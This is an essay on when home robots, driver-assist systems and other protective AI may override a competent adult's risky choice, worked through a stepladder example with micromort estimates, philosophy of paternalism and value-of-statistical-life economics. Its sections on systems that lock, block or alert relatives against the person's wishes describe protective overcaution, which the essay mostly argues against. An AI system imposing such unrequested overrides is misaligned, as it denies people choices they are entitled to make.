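# Respecting a person's own risk tolerance in AI systems that prevent harm

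## What protective systems do, and how small risks are counted

A protective system is a machine or program that can detect a danger to a person and act to reduce it. Examples include cars that brake on their own, home robots that watch for falls, and chatbots that respond when a user mentions self-harm. Many of the people these systems protect are competent adults, meaning they can understand, weigh and communicate the decision at hand. Some of the dangers are ones these adults have chosen to accept.

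Suppose a woman of 85 who lives alone with a home robot gets out a stepladder to change the bulb in her hall. She knows she could fall, but she would rather do it now than wait for her son's visit on Sunday. The robot, which can see her and the ladder, could do nothing, play a reminder, stand in her way or message her son. The more forceful options may make a fall less likely, but they also give her less control over the decision. How large must the risk be before the robot steps in? And should its settings follow her own risk tolerance or somebody else's? Philosophers use the word "paternalism" for interfering with a person's choice, without consent, for that person's own good, and they disagree about when it is justified. To judge whether it is justified here, somebody first has to know how large the risk is.

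The case is ordinary. For *Ladder Use in Older People* (2021), Hicks, Pliner and colleagues questioned and tested 102 people aged 65 and over who lived independently in Sydney. 61% used a stepladder at least once a month and 96% at least once a year, and the most common job was changing a light bulb (70%). The participants were fairly healthy and were 73 on average, so a woman of 85 would have been among the oldest.

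### From sensing to acting

A protective system senses the person and the surroundings, estimates the probability of harm if it does nothing, predicts how far each available intervention would lower that probability, and chooses an action. If *p* is the probability of harm when the system does nothing and *p*ₐ is the probability when it takes action *a*, the benefit of acting is *p* − *p*ₐ. This can be much smaller than *p*. For example, a reminder to be careful does little for someone who is already being careful. The benefit can even be negative, since a robot that grabs at a woman on the third step may make her fall.

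*From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) describes a home system built around the Unitree Go1, a commercial robot dog. A camera checks for a sudden drop of the body, five seconds of lying down and five seconds of closed eyes, while a microphone picks up phrases such as "I fell". Each sign adds a fixed weight to a risk score: 0.55 for a fall, 0.50 for distressed speech, 0.35 for lying down and 0.25 for closed eyes, up to a maximum of 1. If the score reaches 0.50, or if the camera detects only lying down or closed eyes, the robot stops moving, raises its body slightly, plays the question "Are you okay?" and starts a 60-second countdown. Further signs can cut the countdown to 40 seconds (from a score of 0.70) or 20 seconds (from 0.90). If the person answers "okay", the episode ends. If nobody answers, the system sounds an alarm and alerts other devices in the home,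 and it can also email or text chosen contacts.

Meng and colleagues state that the score is not a calibrated probability. They set the weights by hand, and a score of 0.55 does not mean that 55 out of 100 such drops are emergencies. Their 105 automated trials and 25 staged physical trials confirmed that the rules run as written. One researcher performed all the physical trials, so they don't show how well the system would detect trouble in an older person's home. The system also doesn't predict how much an alert would help. That omission matters a good deal for the woman with the light bulb, who is not yet in any trouble, but hardly at all for someone unconscious on the floor, who plainly needs help.

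In her case, the robot would need to estimate the risk before anything goes wrong. *Assessing Physical Frailty and Fall-Risk Indicators with Social Robots* (2026) describes a robot that takes older adults through standard tests of frailty and fall risk. Over six months, 81 people used it in a rehabilitation centre's research laboratory. Its overall scores on the SPPB, a short set of tests covering balance, walking and rising from a chair, showed good agreement with a therapist's (κ = 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). These scores measure how frail someone is, but they don't give the chance that this person will fall off this ladder today.

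### The ladder of interventions

The actions open to a protective system differ in how much they leave to the person. With the light bulb as the example, they run roughly in this order:

1. Inform: the robot displays the highest step on which the ladder's maker advises standing.
2. Warn: it plays a message that nobody is holding the ladder and that she could fall.
3. Delay or ask for confirmation: the cupboard that holds the ladder stays locked for a minute, or until she confirms that she wants it.
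4. Resist: the robot parks at the foot of the ladder, where she can push it aside with some effort.
5. Block: the cupboard stays locked whatever she does.
6. Call a third party: the robot sends a message to her son.

The information on the lower rungs would be relevant to many people. In the Sydney study, 61% of participants used ladders with nobody holding them, and 43% of stepladder users stood higher than the recommended step.

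An override is an action by a protective system that prevents or reverses what the person is trying to do. Blocking is always an override. Resistance becomes one when the person is too weak to overcome it, so the same robot in the same spot may annoy a man of 40 but stop a woman of 85. A delay is an override for as long as it lasts.

Calling a third party is hard to place in this order. It doesn't stop her by itself, and she may have changed the bulb before her son reads the message. But it tells him what she is doing in her own home, and he may press her to give up the ladder for good. Designers of care technology often include this step. One example in *An Event-triggered System for Social Persuasion and Danger Alert* (2025) is CareBot, a robot that monitors an older person's blood pressure and pulse and has a mobile app that can text the person's location to caregivers. Meng and colleagues'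 system contacts a third party unless the person acts to prevent it. Once the alarm has started, the command "stop" halts the robot's movement but leaves the alerts running, and cancelling them takes two "reset" commands within ten seconds.

Some protective actions leave the person's choice intact. According to the United States Parachute Association's *How Safe is Skydiving?*, at least 90% of experienced skydivers carry a device that releases the reserve parachute if the main one fails to deploy. The device works automatically, and the skydiver still gets to jump. A robot could likewise hold the ladder steady while the woman in the hall climbs it, which would make much of the argument about overriding her unnecessary.

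### Counting small chances of death

Most of the risks at issue are so small that percentages are awkward. Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer and pioneer of decision analysis, proposed measuring them in micromorts. A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. Howard (1989), in *Microrisks for Medical Decision Analysis*, treats it as one case of a "microprobability", a one-in-a-million chance of any stated outcome. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, compare a micromort to the chance that 20 tossed coins all land heads, which is about the same. They also calculate a daily baseline. In 2008, accidents, violence and other external causes killed about 18,000 of the 54 million people in England and Wales, which averages roughly one micromort per person per day.

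A figure in micromorts means little without a unit of exposure, such as a mile, a jump or a year. The table draws on Spiegelhalter and Pearson, the parachute association and the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025). The Department's report gives deaths per billion miles, which convert directly to micromorts. The marathon figure comes from Scientific American's *The Creepy Calculus of Measuring Death Risk*.

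| Activity | Micromorts | Unit of exposure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling by car, Great Britain, 2024 | 0.27 | 100 miles | Department for Transport |
| Cycling, Great Britain, 2024 | 2.3 | 100 miles | Department for Transport |
| Walking (road collisions only), Great Britain, 2024 | 2.6 | 100 miles | Department for Transport |
| Skydiving, United States, 2025 | 4.6 | one jump | USPA |
| Running a marathon | 7 | one race | Scientific American |
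| General anaesthetic, without the operation | 10 | one operation | Spiegelhalter and Pearson |
| Motorcycling, Great Britain, 2024 | 11.5 | 100 miles | Department for Transport |

These numbers are less precise than they look. The car figure divides the deaths of all occupants by the miles that vehicles travelled, so it somewhat overstates the risk to each person in a shared car. The skydiving figure doubled from 2.3 in 2024 to 4.6 in 2025 because deaths rose from nine to 16; over the ten years to 2025 it averages about 4.3. Every entry is also a population average. Spiegelhalter and Pearson warn that such averages are neither the reader's own risk nor that of a person drawn at random, and they use them as ballpark figures for judging a particular case.

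The same activity can seem much more or less dangerous depending on whether its risk is counted per event or per year. Small independent risks can be added with little error, so *n* events at *m* micromorts each come to about *n* × *m* micromorts. One skydive, at 4.6 micromorts, carries less risk than a general anaesthetic, but 200 skydives in a year come to about 920. Howard put the average American's risk from motor vehicles at about 270 micromorts a year, which is less than one a day. Falls are a larger danger in old age. *QuickStats* (2026), a bulletin from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives death rates from accidental falls in 2024 that convert to 748 micromorts a year for men aged 65 and over and 666 for women, with the highest rates from age 85. An older American's risk from all falls is therefore about two micromorts a day, and most of those falls don't involve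 a ladder. A robot deciding about one climb should count the risk of that climb. The yearly total is relevant to other decisions, such as whether to get rid of the ladder.

No source gives the risk of a single climb, but it can be roughly estimated. Hicks and colleagues cite rates of domestic ladder falls among older people as high as 2.13 per 1,000 a year. The average for Denmark is 0.80 per 1,000 people, according to *Ladder Use Ability, Behavior and Exposure by Age and Gender*. If someone at the higher rate climbs once a month, each climb carries about a 180-in-a-million chance of a fall. It is harder to say how many of those falls would be fatal. Socias, Chaumont Menéndez and colleagues (2014), in *Occupational Ladder Fall Injuries*, counted 113 deaths among American workers in 2011 and about 34,000 injuries treated in emergency departments, or one death for every 300 injuries. At that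 ratio, the risk of death is about 0.6 micromorts per climb, but most workers are much younger than 85. *Characteristics, injuries, and clinical outcomes of geriatric trauma patients in Japan* found that 11.4% of patients aged 80 and over in a Japanese trauma registry died in hospital after a fall on stairs, and 30.5% after a fall from a height. The stairs figure would put the risk at about 20 micromorts per climb, which is probably too high because a trauma registry leaves out people who fall and get up again. The plausible risk therefore ranges from well under that of one skydive to about that of four, in large part because we don't know how badly a fall would hurt this particular woman.

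### Death and injury

Micromorts count only deaths, and for many older people death is not the outcome they fear most. *Factors Associated with a Disposition-Based Indicator of Severe Injury Among Older Adults* attributes about 3 million emergency visits and 1 million hospital stays a year to falls among older Americans. The worst ladder injuries can cause permanent damage. *Long term impact of ladder-related injuries as measured by the AQoL instrument* cites a report on patients who needed intensive care after a ladder fall. A year later, over half the survivors could not live independently. For someone who prizes living alone, that may be nearly as bad as dying. Howard's *On Fates Comparable to Death* (1984) adds "microdisability" values to micromorts so that people can weigh both kinds of harm.

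A system tuned only to prevent deaths would miss most stepladder accidents. Counting only deaths can also rank activities wrongly. Per mile, cyclists and pedestrians in Great Britain die on the roads at almost the same rate, but the Department for Transport records 4,128 cycling casualties of all severities per billion miles, against 1,239 for walking. Deaths and injuries can also move in opposite directions. Final figures for 2025, reported by the transport research company TRL (2026), show that road deaths fell 4% from 2024 while the total number of people killed or seriously injured rose 4%.

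### Risk, belief, tolerance and value

Even if the robot's estimate of the risk is good, the woman's decision also depends on her risk perception (how large she believes the risk to be) and her risk tolerance (how much risk she will accept for a given benefit). How much she wants to change the bulb today matters too.

Behaviour alone does not reveal which of these is at work. Hicks and colleagues asked participants separately about their concern over falling from a ladder, their climbing ability and their everyday risk-taking, and tested their strength and balance. They compared the 44 people who reported four or more unsafe ladder habits with the 57 who reported fewer. The unsafe group worried less about falling and took more risks in daily life, which suggests higher tolerance or lower perceived risk. But they were also stronger and better balanced, so some of them may have been right to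 think they were in less danger than other people. A camera system can detect an old man overreaching on a ladder, but not whether he is reckless, mistaken or skilled.

Fear is also a poor guide to risk. The Scientific American writer knows that cycling to work in Darmstadt is statistically far more dangerous than flying, yet feels no stress on the bicycle.

The value of the activity is the easiest of these to overlook, because a robot's sensors can detect a ladder but not the person's reason for climbing it. Giving up an activity also has drawbacks. *Research of Fall Detection and Fall Prevention Technologies*, a 2026 review, describes how falls lead to fear of falling, which leads to less physical activity, social isolation and a lower quality of life. A robot that makes its owner afraid to walk down her own hall could add to these problems.

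A small formula keeps these quantities apart. Let *v* be what changing the bulb today is worth to the woman, *r* the number of micromorts she believes the climb carries, and *k* the least benefit she would accept in return for one micromort. Leaving injury aside, she climbs if

*v* > *k* × *r*.

A person with high risk tolerance has a low *k*. Economists measure *k* in money, and when *k* is scaled up to one expected death, it is called the value of a statistical life. Suppose she believes the climb carries 1 micromort when it really carries 10. If *v* is between *k* and 10*k*, knowing the true risk would change her decision, so a robot that informs her helps her choose by her own standards. If *v* is more than 10*k*, she would climb even if she knew the true risk. The robot could then stop her only by resisting or blocking, which would replace her *k* or her *v* with one that somebody else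 chose.

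## When overruling a competent adult is paternalism, and when it might be justified

A robot that locks the ladder cupboard against the woman in the hall overrides her. Whether the override is also paternalistic depends on who set up the lock, why they did so, and whether she agreed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposes that X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing (or omitting) Z when three conditions hold:

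1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X acts without Y's consent.
3. X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

If the woman asked for the lock herself last month, the second condition fails because she consented in advance. If the manufacturer fitted it purely to avoid lawsuits, the third fails, even though the lock keeps her off the ladder just as effectively. An override can therefore fall outside the definition of paternalism and still give her good reason to resent it. Interference also does not require force. Dworkin lists lying among the clear cases, so a robot that falsely told her the ladder was broken would meet the first condition even if the cupboard were unlocked.

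X is presumably whoever wrote the rule that closes the lock, or the son who switched it on, rather than the robot. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021) argue in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* that AI systems are not moral agents, at least currently, and so cannot literally respect or disrespect anyone. There are still norms about how such systems ought to be, and the people who design and use the systems have a duty to meet those norms.

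### The unsafe bridge

Soft paternalists interfere only when a choice may be uninformed or not voluntary, while hard paternalists sometimes interfere even when it is both informed and voluntary. The usual example comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), in which a person starts to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill argues that anyone may pull him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty means doing what one wants, and the man does not want to fall into the water.

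Mill then adds a limit that matters more for protective systems than the bridge example does. When there is "only a danger of mischief", not a certainty, only the person himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect. The woman's climb carries roughly a 180-in-a-million chance of a fall, so on Mill's view the robot may warn her but may not lock the cupboard. The exception for absorption could still apply once she is up the ladder, because she may not notice it has begun to slide while she is straining to reach the light fitting.

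Later writers added a reason to stop someone briefly. In Dworkin's version of the story, the person on the bridge speaks only Japanese, so nobody can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows, and would let him go if he does, even if he means to kill himself. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg set a similar limit in 1971. As Richard Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes him, the state may prevent self-regarding harmful conduct only when the conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when a temporary intervention is necessary to find out whether it is. That would allow a home robot a question and a short delay, which should end when she answers.

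Tackling a man on a bridge can be "soft" paternalism in this sense, even though it uses force. Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, a defence of coercive paternalism, points out that writers also use "soft" and "hard" to describe methods, with "soft" for incentives and "hard" for making an action impossible. This difference in method is less sharp than it looks. Mill thought a tax meant purely to make alcohol harder to get differed from a ban only in degree, because it amounts to a ban for anyone who can't pay.

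Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with a person's means, which he calls "weak" paternalism, from interfering with her ends, which he calls "strong." A means paternalist may stop a man from jumping out of a window if the man believes he will float to the ground. If the man jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important, only an ends paternalist would stop him. In the formula *v* > *k* × *r*, a means paternalist may correct only *r*, the woman's estimate of the risk, while an ends paternalist may also replace her *v* or her *k*.

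### The case against hard paternalism

Opponents of hard paternalism usually start by arguing that outsiders know too little about the person they want to protect. In *On Liberty*, Mill argues that each person cares more about his own well-being than others do, and that even the most ordinary man or woman knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit the particular person. Mill considers his strongest argument to be that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

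People do misjudge their own interests. Andre and Velasquez (1991), in *For Your Own Good*, mention critics of Mill who point to people with low self-esteem or a history of childhood abuse, some of whom tend towards self-destructive choices. Dworkin, in an early essay also called *Paternalism*, objects more generally that an argument from good consequences can establish a presumption against interference but can't support an absolute ban. The strength of that presumption depends on how much outsiders know, which protective systems may change. A robot with a good model of the woman's balance might estimate her chance of falling better than she can, but have no more information than before about what the bulb is worth to her. Better sensors therefore weaken Mill's argument about facts but have little effect on his argument about ends.

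Even if the robot did know her ends, many philosophers would still object, because they think choosing has a value of its own. Mill wrote that a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", even if some other way would be better in itself. Economists have run experiments to measure how much people value having the choice. Feinberg turned the value of choosing into a right. According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg held that the harm a person risks to herself through a sufficiently voluntary choice is never a good reason for a criminal ban, however great the harm or mild the coercion. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) quotes his reason, that "sovereignty is an all or nothing concept".

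Both versions have a drawback. If choosing is one good among others, other goods can outweigh it. Andre and Velasquez describe seat-belt laws as a case in which some philosophers think the loss of freedom is minor next to the lives saved. If choosing is an absolute right, even the slightest coercion over a trivial choice is wrong when the person's life is at stake, which many people find hard to accept. One choice can also destroy later ones. Even Mill would not enforce a contract by which someone sold himself into slavery, because the seller gives up all future use of his liberty. That argument doesn't extend to the woman in the hall, although a bad ladder fall could end her ability to live alone, because she accepts only a small chance of losing some later choices, while the slave is certain to lose all of his.

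The remaining objection is that overruling people is disrespectful even when it does them good. Its modern form comes from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, whose account is set out and then criticised in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?* (Fox, 2019). On Shiffrin's account, A behaves paternalistically towards B when A aims to affect B or her sphere of legitimate agency, substitutes A's judgment or agency for B's on B's own interests or other matters within B's control, and does so on the ground that A's judgment or agency is in some respect superior. In Fox's example, Angus is giving up smoking, and his brother Malcolm, who expects him to fail, buys up his favourite brand from the local shops every morning. Malcolm takes away nothing that Angus had a right to, but he still treats him like a child. The objection can apply even when the person overruling has better judgment. In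 an example from LSE's *Identity Threat*, Ursula may accept that Tina is better at judging where Ursula should study without accepting that Tina is entitled to steer the choice.

Shiffrin calls this a "special" insult, but Fox denies that there is one. He thinks paternalists show the same lack of respect that people show one another in many other ways, and that genuine concern for the person softens the disrespect and partly excuses the paternalist. According to Andrew Cohen's review of *In Our Best Interest* (2018), Jason Hanna objects that the same reasoning would make widely accepted practices insulting. Teachers who require adult students to hand in drafts also doubt that the students will act prudently on their own, yet few people find that offensive. Hardly anyone now feels insulted by seat-belt laws either.

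Machines complicate the argument about insult in a way these philosophers did not discuss. If Laitinen and Sahlgren are right, any insult comes from the people who make or set up the robot, because the robot itself can't insult anyone. A son who switches on the lock because he is worried has Fox's partial excuse. A company that ships the lock as the default for every customer over 80 has a weaker claim to that excuse, because it has judged the competence of people it has never met. The company is more like the impartial utilitarian in Fox's paper, who interferes in people's lives to raise total happiness without caring about them as individuals.

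### The case for overruling people

Sarah Conly starts from the finding by psychologists and behavioural economists that people regularly choose means that defeat their own goals, and she thinks that care and introspection can't cure this. If a man is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink, and he won't listen, she would grab his arm. She argues that many ordinary choices are essentially the same. Most smokers, she writes, wish they had never started, yet after years of education and heavy taxes about 20% of American adults still smoked at the time of her book. She would therefore ban cigarettes. She is a means paternalist, because she would use coercion to help people reach their own goals and doesn't want to impose values they don't hold.

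Conly also attacks the line between soft and hard paternalism. Many motorcyclists who ride without a helmet know that it increases their risk of grave injury, but they may not vividly imagine life after such an injury. Are they informed? She finds only differences of degree between being informed and being ignorant, and concludes that costs and benefits have to settle each case. A coercive measure must meet four criteria:

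1. The activity really conflicts with the person's own long-term ends.
2. The measure works, both in stopping the activity and in achieving the purpose behind that.
3. The benefits exceed the costs, including the psychological ones.
4. No other measure would achieve the goal more efficiently.

The locked cupboard does badly by these standards. If the woman's main goal is to keep living at home, a fall would threaten it, but changing her own bulbs may be part of what she means by living at home. The lock may also fail to make her safer, because she can stand on a chair instead. (Conly's own example is a ban on cupcakes that leads people to eat layer cake.) At 180 falls per million climbs, even a perfect lock would have to block about 5,600 climbs to prevent one fall, frustrating someone each time. A robot that held the ladder steady would probably do more good with fewer drawbacks. Conly's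 test therefore gives the same result as Mill's for an everyday risk of this size, though the two differ on large risks that people take knowingly.

Hanna takes the simpler position that advancing some of a person's interests is always a valid reason to intervene, and that intervention is permissible when it serves her best interest overall and wrongs no third party. Feinberg would not let the state force motorcyclists to wear helmets, but he would let it require a safety course, after which each rider could decide. Hanna replies that if the course is justified because it is good for riders who don't want it, there is nothing distinctively wrong with paternalism. If that benefit can't justify the course, he argues, then requiring it is itself hard paternalism, because it limits a rider's freedom to choose how he makes up his mind. The same dilemma arises if a robot makes the woman sit through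 a safety message before it unlocks the cupboard, though letting her skip the message would avoid most of the problem.

Cohen replies that some people reasonably want a life in which they make their own choices and bear the consequences. Such a person doesn't want to fail, but she would rather be free to fail than be steered, so overriding her for her own good goes against part of what she counts as her good. Hanna's conclusion therefore doesn't follow for people who hold this view. The reply leaves open how many people hold it and how much safety they would give up to make their own choices.

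Conly's antifreeze case has a different weakness. The drinker is wrong about what is in the glass, so a soft paternalist would stop him too, and the case is little help in deciding whether to overrule people who know the facts. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, describes such a person. Fatima loves loud concerts and ignores her doctors' warning that without earplugs she may lose her hearing within the year. Presumably she values both her hearing and the music, so an observer who calls her choice an error has to decide how much hearing a concert is worth. Conly promises not to impose ends that people don't have, but overruling Fatima would impose a different weighting of the ends she does have. In the case of smokers, Conly can at least point to widespread regret. Without such evidence, calling a choice an error may mean only that the observer would have chosen differently.

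Conly's argument also doesn't transfer easily from governments to companies. She defends laws passed by a democratically elected government, but the public doesn't vote on a home robot's default settings. She also explicitly doesn't want individuals to go around interfering in each other's lives.

### Capacity and the dignity of risk

Any version of the soft view needs a way to tell who can decide for themselves. English law has one in the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales to people aged 16 and over. Under the Act, others must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. She lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to do at least one of the following at the time:

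- understand the relevant information, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding one way or another;
- retain it long enough to decide;
- use or weigh it in reaching the decision;
- communicate the decision by any means.

No one may treat her as unable to decide before taking all practicable steps to help her do so, or merely because her decision is unwise. If the woman can explain that she might fall, that a broken hip could put her in hospital, and that she would rather take that risk than sit in a dark hall until Sunday, she has the capacity to make this decision, even if her son thinks it foolish.

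The word "merely" allows a risky act to count as a reason to check someone's capacity. If a woman who has always refused to climb anything starts up a ladder at three in the morning and can't say why, her behaviour is a good reason to check, but it doesn't settle the result. A system that observes only behaviour will struggle to respect this difference, because the easiest inference for it to make is that a person who does something risky lacks capacity, and the Act forbids that inference. A single setting for "user has dementia" would be no better, because capacity is specific to each decision. Someone who can't manage her investments may still be able to decide whether to change a light bulb.

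The Act also partly answers Conly's argument that competent people sometimes think just as incompetent people do. The errors she describes affect nearly everyone and involve no impairment of the mind or brain, so they don't amount to incapacity under the Act. She could fairly reply that the law draws the line in the wrong place.

A person who fails the capacity test still has an interest in taking risks. Those acting for her must act in her best interests and consider whether something less restrictive would serve the purpose as well. Robert Perske, an American advocate for people with intellectual disabilities, argued in a 1972 essay on what he called "the dignity of risk" that overprotection can look kind and still strip people of their dignity, because it denies them the ordinary risks through which everyone else learns and grows. His argument does not depend on capacity, since he was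 writing about people whom institutions often treated as incapable of deciding anything.

It does leave open how much risk is enough. "Ordinary" is a rough standard, but by it the woman has a strong case, since changing a bulb was the most common reason for using a stepladder in the Sydney study. Her knowledge of the risk also matters. If one of the ladder's legs has cracked and she hasn't noticed, letting her find out while climbing does not respect her dignity, and the robot should tell her.

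### A power that nobody uses

Suppose the robot can lock the cupboard whenever its rules allow, but in ten years it never does. The woman in the hall has lost no freedom if freedom is the absence of interference, but the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit rejects that definition. His *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in a person's choices, whether or not they use it. His example is a slave whose kindly master never gives an unwelcome order. The slave does as he likes only while the master's goodwill lasts, so he has good reason to keep the master happy. The woman might likewise begin to wonder whether the robot will let her use the ladder today, or she might change her bulbs while it is charging.

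Domination in Pettit's sense is a relation between agents, so the manufacturer, who can change the rules overnight with a software update, and the son, who may have the password, are more likely to dominate her than the robot is. They dominate her if they can decide when the cupboard locks without having to consider what she wants. If she can read the rules, change them and switch the lock off, the same robot gives nobody arbitrary power over her. On this view, a system is not acceptable just because it has never wrongly interfered with her, but its ability to override her need not be wrong if she controls it.

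Critics of Pettit, among them Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, hold that unfreedom depends on how probable interference is. They argue that a lock that will certainly never close does not reduce her freedom, and that if every unused power counted, her freedom would depend on every neighbour strong enough to carry off the ladder. Pettit can answer that law and custom already restrain the neighbours. The critics have a point about a lock that will *certainly* never close. But if software controls the lock, ten years without it closing are evidence only about the versions that ran during that time, and the next update may behave differently. Someone who cares only about the probability of interference therefore still has a reason to want control over the updates.

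### When other people are at risk

So far, only the woman has been likely to get hurt. Mill's principle protects her only in that case, because he allows society to use force to prevent harm to others. He places the boundary at "a definite risk of damage" to another individual or to the public. He writes that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a soldier or policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. A risk to other people doesn't justify stopping her if they freely accept it. Her conduct is still self-regarding in Mill's sense if an adult nephew offers to hold the ladder, knowing that she might land on him, but not if a toddler is playing underneath.

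If a woman takes a risk and falls, her son will grieve and a hospital will have to treat her. Andre and Velasquez report the argument that, because foolish injuries always impose emotional and financial costs on other people, paternalism might always be justified. Mill anticipated this argument. He accepted that someone who neglects a definite duty, such as supporting a family or paying creditors, may have to answer for that, but he thought society could bear more diffuse harm for the sake of freedom. He may have underestimated the financial cost, especially where taxpayers fund most health care. But if every indirect cost counts as harm to others, so does sitting at home without exercise, and hardly any conduct remains private.

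Mill also said that if society is going to punish adults for neglecting themselves, he would rather it did so openly, for their own sake, than under a pretence. A company that defends a lock by citing the burden on hospitals should be able to show that this burden alone would justify the lock.

When a person's choice puts others in real danger, some but not all of the arguments against overriding it no longer apply. Suppose a man drives much too fast through a town because he is late. He knows better than anyone what being on time is worth to him, but he has no special knowledge of what risk the pedestrians would accept, and no authority to accept it for them. Feinberg's sovereignty covers only self-regarding conduct, so it doesn't protect his speeding. Being mentally able to weigh a risk doesn't give him the right to impose it on others. The objection that overriding him is insulting also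 loses most of its force, because a car that brakes for a pedestrian implies no doubt about his ability to run his own life.

The value of choosing still counts, but now as one consideration among several. It is a reason to prefer a warning to automatic braking whenever the warning would protect pedestrians equally well. Pettit's worry still applies in full, because a manufacturer that could stop every car at will would hold enormous power, which somebody would have to keep in check. But pedestrians would now have as good a claim as drivers to a say in how that is done.

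Many cases involve risk both to the person herself and to others. A designer can then ask whether the danger to others would justify the override on its own. If so, her own risk tolerance doesn't matter. Otherwise, the override is at least partly paternalistic, and the designer has to answer the objections to paternalism. Suppose the woman's bulb is above a shared staircase, and a neighbour is about to walk underneath. The robot could ask the neighbour to wait a minute, which would deal with the risk to the neighbour and leave only the risk to the woman.

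## The value of a statistical life and how it is estimated

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is the price people put on a small risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. Governments use it to decide whether a safer road junction or a cleaner power station is worth its cost. A company that makes protective systems could use it to decide how much inconvenience to impose on users to prevent one death.

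Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay at most $142 (their willingness to pay) to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and removing the hazard would prevent one death on average, so their VSL is $14.2 million. Each person has valued a reduction of ten micromorts at $142, or $14.20 per micromort, and has not put a price on a whole life. For a person with average preferences, $14.20 is the *k* in the formula for the woman's ladder.

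### From lives to risks

Until the 1960s, economists who needed a value for a life mostly used the person's earnings, sometimes after subtracting what the person consumed. This method gives the life of an 85-year-old woman without a job a value of zero, or a negative value if her consumption is subtracted.

*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces the alternative back to the RAND Corporation, an American think tank that did research for the Air Force. A RAND study completed in 1950 compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers for an attack on the Soviet Union. The analysts recommended sending large numbers of cheap propeller planes, many of them decoys, and accepting heavy losses. They had given the crews' lives zero weight because they saw no way to quantify them. The Air Force, many of whose commanders were former pilots, was furious.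 RAND's economists then began asking what weight a life should have and who should set it. In 1951, six of them wrote that the Air Force would presumably choose the weight, and that its choice would imply "a definite exchange ratio between lives and dollars".

Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, looked for such ratios in a 1963 dissertation supervised by the economist Thomas Schelling. From the Air Force's plan to develop an ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber, he calculated that the Air Force valued a pilot's life at a minimum of $1.17 million to $9.0 million. He also noticed that pilots accepted a higher risk of death for about $2,280 in extra pay. Dividing that pay by the added risk would have given $491,000 to $983,000 per expected death, but Carlson didn't do the division. He seems to have thought that the Air Force was deciding about lives, while each pilot was deciding only about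 a risk.

Schelling brought the two together in his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. He asked what it is worth, and to whom, to reduce the statistical probability of death, and declined to say what a human life is worth. His answer was that the valuation of the people who may die is what counts. In Banzhaf's illustration, cleaner air in a city of a million lowers each resident's risk by 1 in 500,000, so the policy can be expected to save two lives. People already pay for such small reductions in their own risk when they choose a car or a job. Economists could therefore learn the value from prices or surveys, without asking an official what a citizen's life is worth.

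Schelling's reasoning partly resembles Mill's, because he wanted public decisions to follow the preferences of the people at risk rather than those of officials who might think they knew better. Using the value of a statistical life is therefore a way to defer to people as a group, although an average can't reflect each person's preferences.

### Where the formula comes from

The standard formula treats a person as choosing between gambles. Let *w* be her wealth and *p* her probability of dying during the period in question. Let *u*(*w*) be the utility of that wealth if she lives, and *v*(*w*) its utility if she dies. (Here *v* is a function, not the value of changing the light bulb.) Money can still have utility to someone who dies, because she may want to leave it to her children. Her expected utility is

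*EU* = (1 − *p*) *u*(*w*) + *p* *v*(*w*).

If her risk rises by a small amount d*p*, her expected utility falls by [*u*(*w*) − *v*(*w*)] d*p*. If she receives a small payment d*w*, it rises by [(1 − *p*) *u*′(*w*) + *p* *v*′(*w*)] d*w*, where *u*′ and *v*′ are the extra utility from one more dollar if she lives and if she dies. The payment exactly makes up for the risk when these two amounts are equal. Rearranging gives

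VSL = d*w*/d*p* = [*u*(*w*) − *v*(*w*)] / [(1 − *p*) *u*′(*w*) + *p* *v*′(*w*)].

Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The Value of a Statistical Life*, derive the same expression for workers, with injury in place of death. In the VSL expression, the numerator is the utility a person would lose by dying, and the denominator is the expected utility of an extra dollar. A low VSL can therefore mean that someone gets little from life or that she badly needs the money.

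The formula gives the rate of exchange between money and risk only for a very small change in risk. For a larger change, a person would have to give up enough money that each remaining dollar would matter more to her, so the rate would change. Suppose a woman has $1.42 million, faces no other risk, and has utility *w*^0.1 if she lives and zero if she dies. Her VSL is then ten times her wealth, or $14.2 million.

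| Risk of death | VSL × risk | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would accept to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $142 | $142 | $142 |
| 1 in 100 | $142,000 | $136,000 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1.42 million | $925,000 | $2.65 million |
| 1 in 2 | $7.1 million | $1.419 million | $1.45 billion |
| Certain death | $14.2 million | $1.42 million (everything) | No sum is enough |

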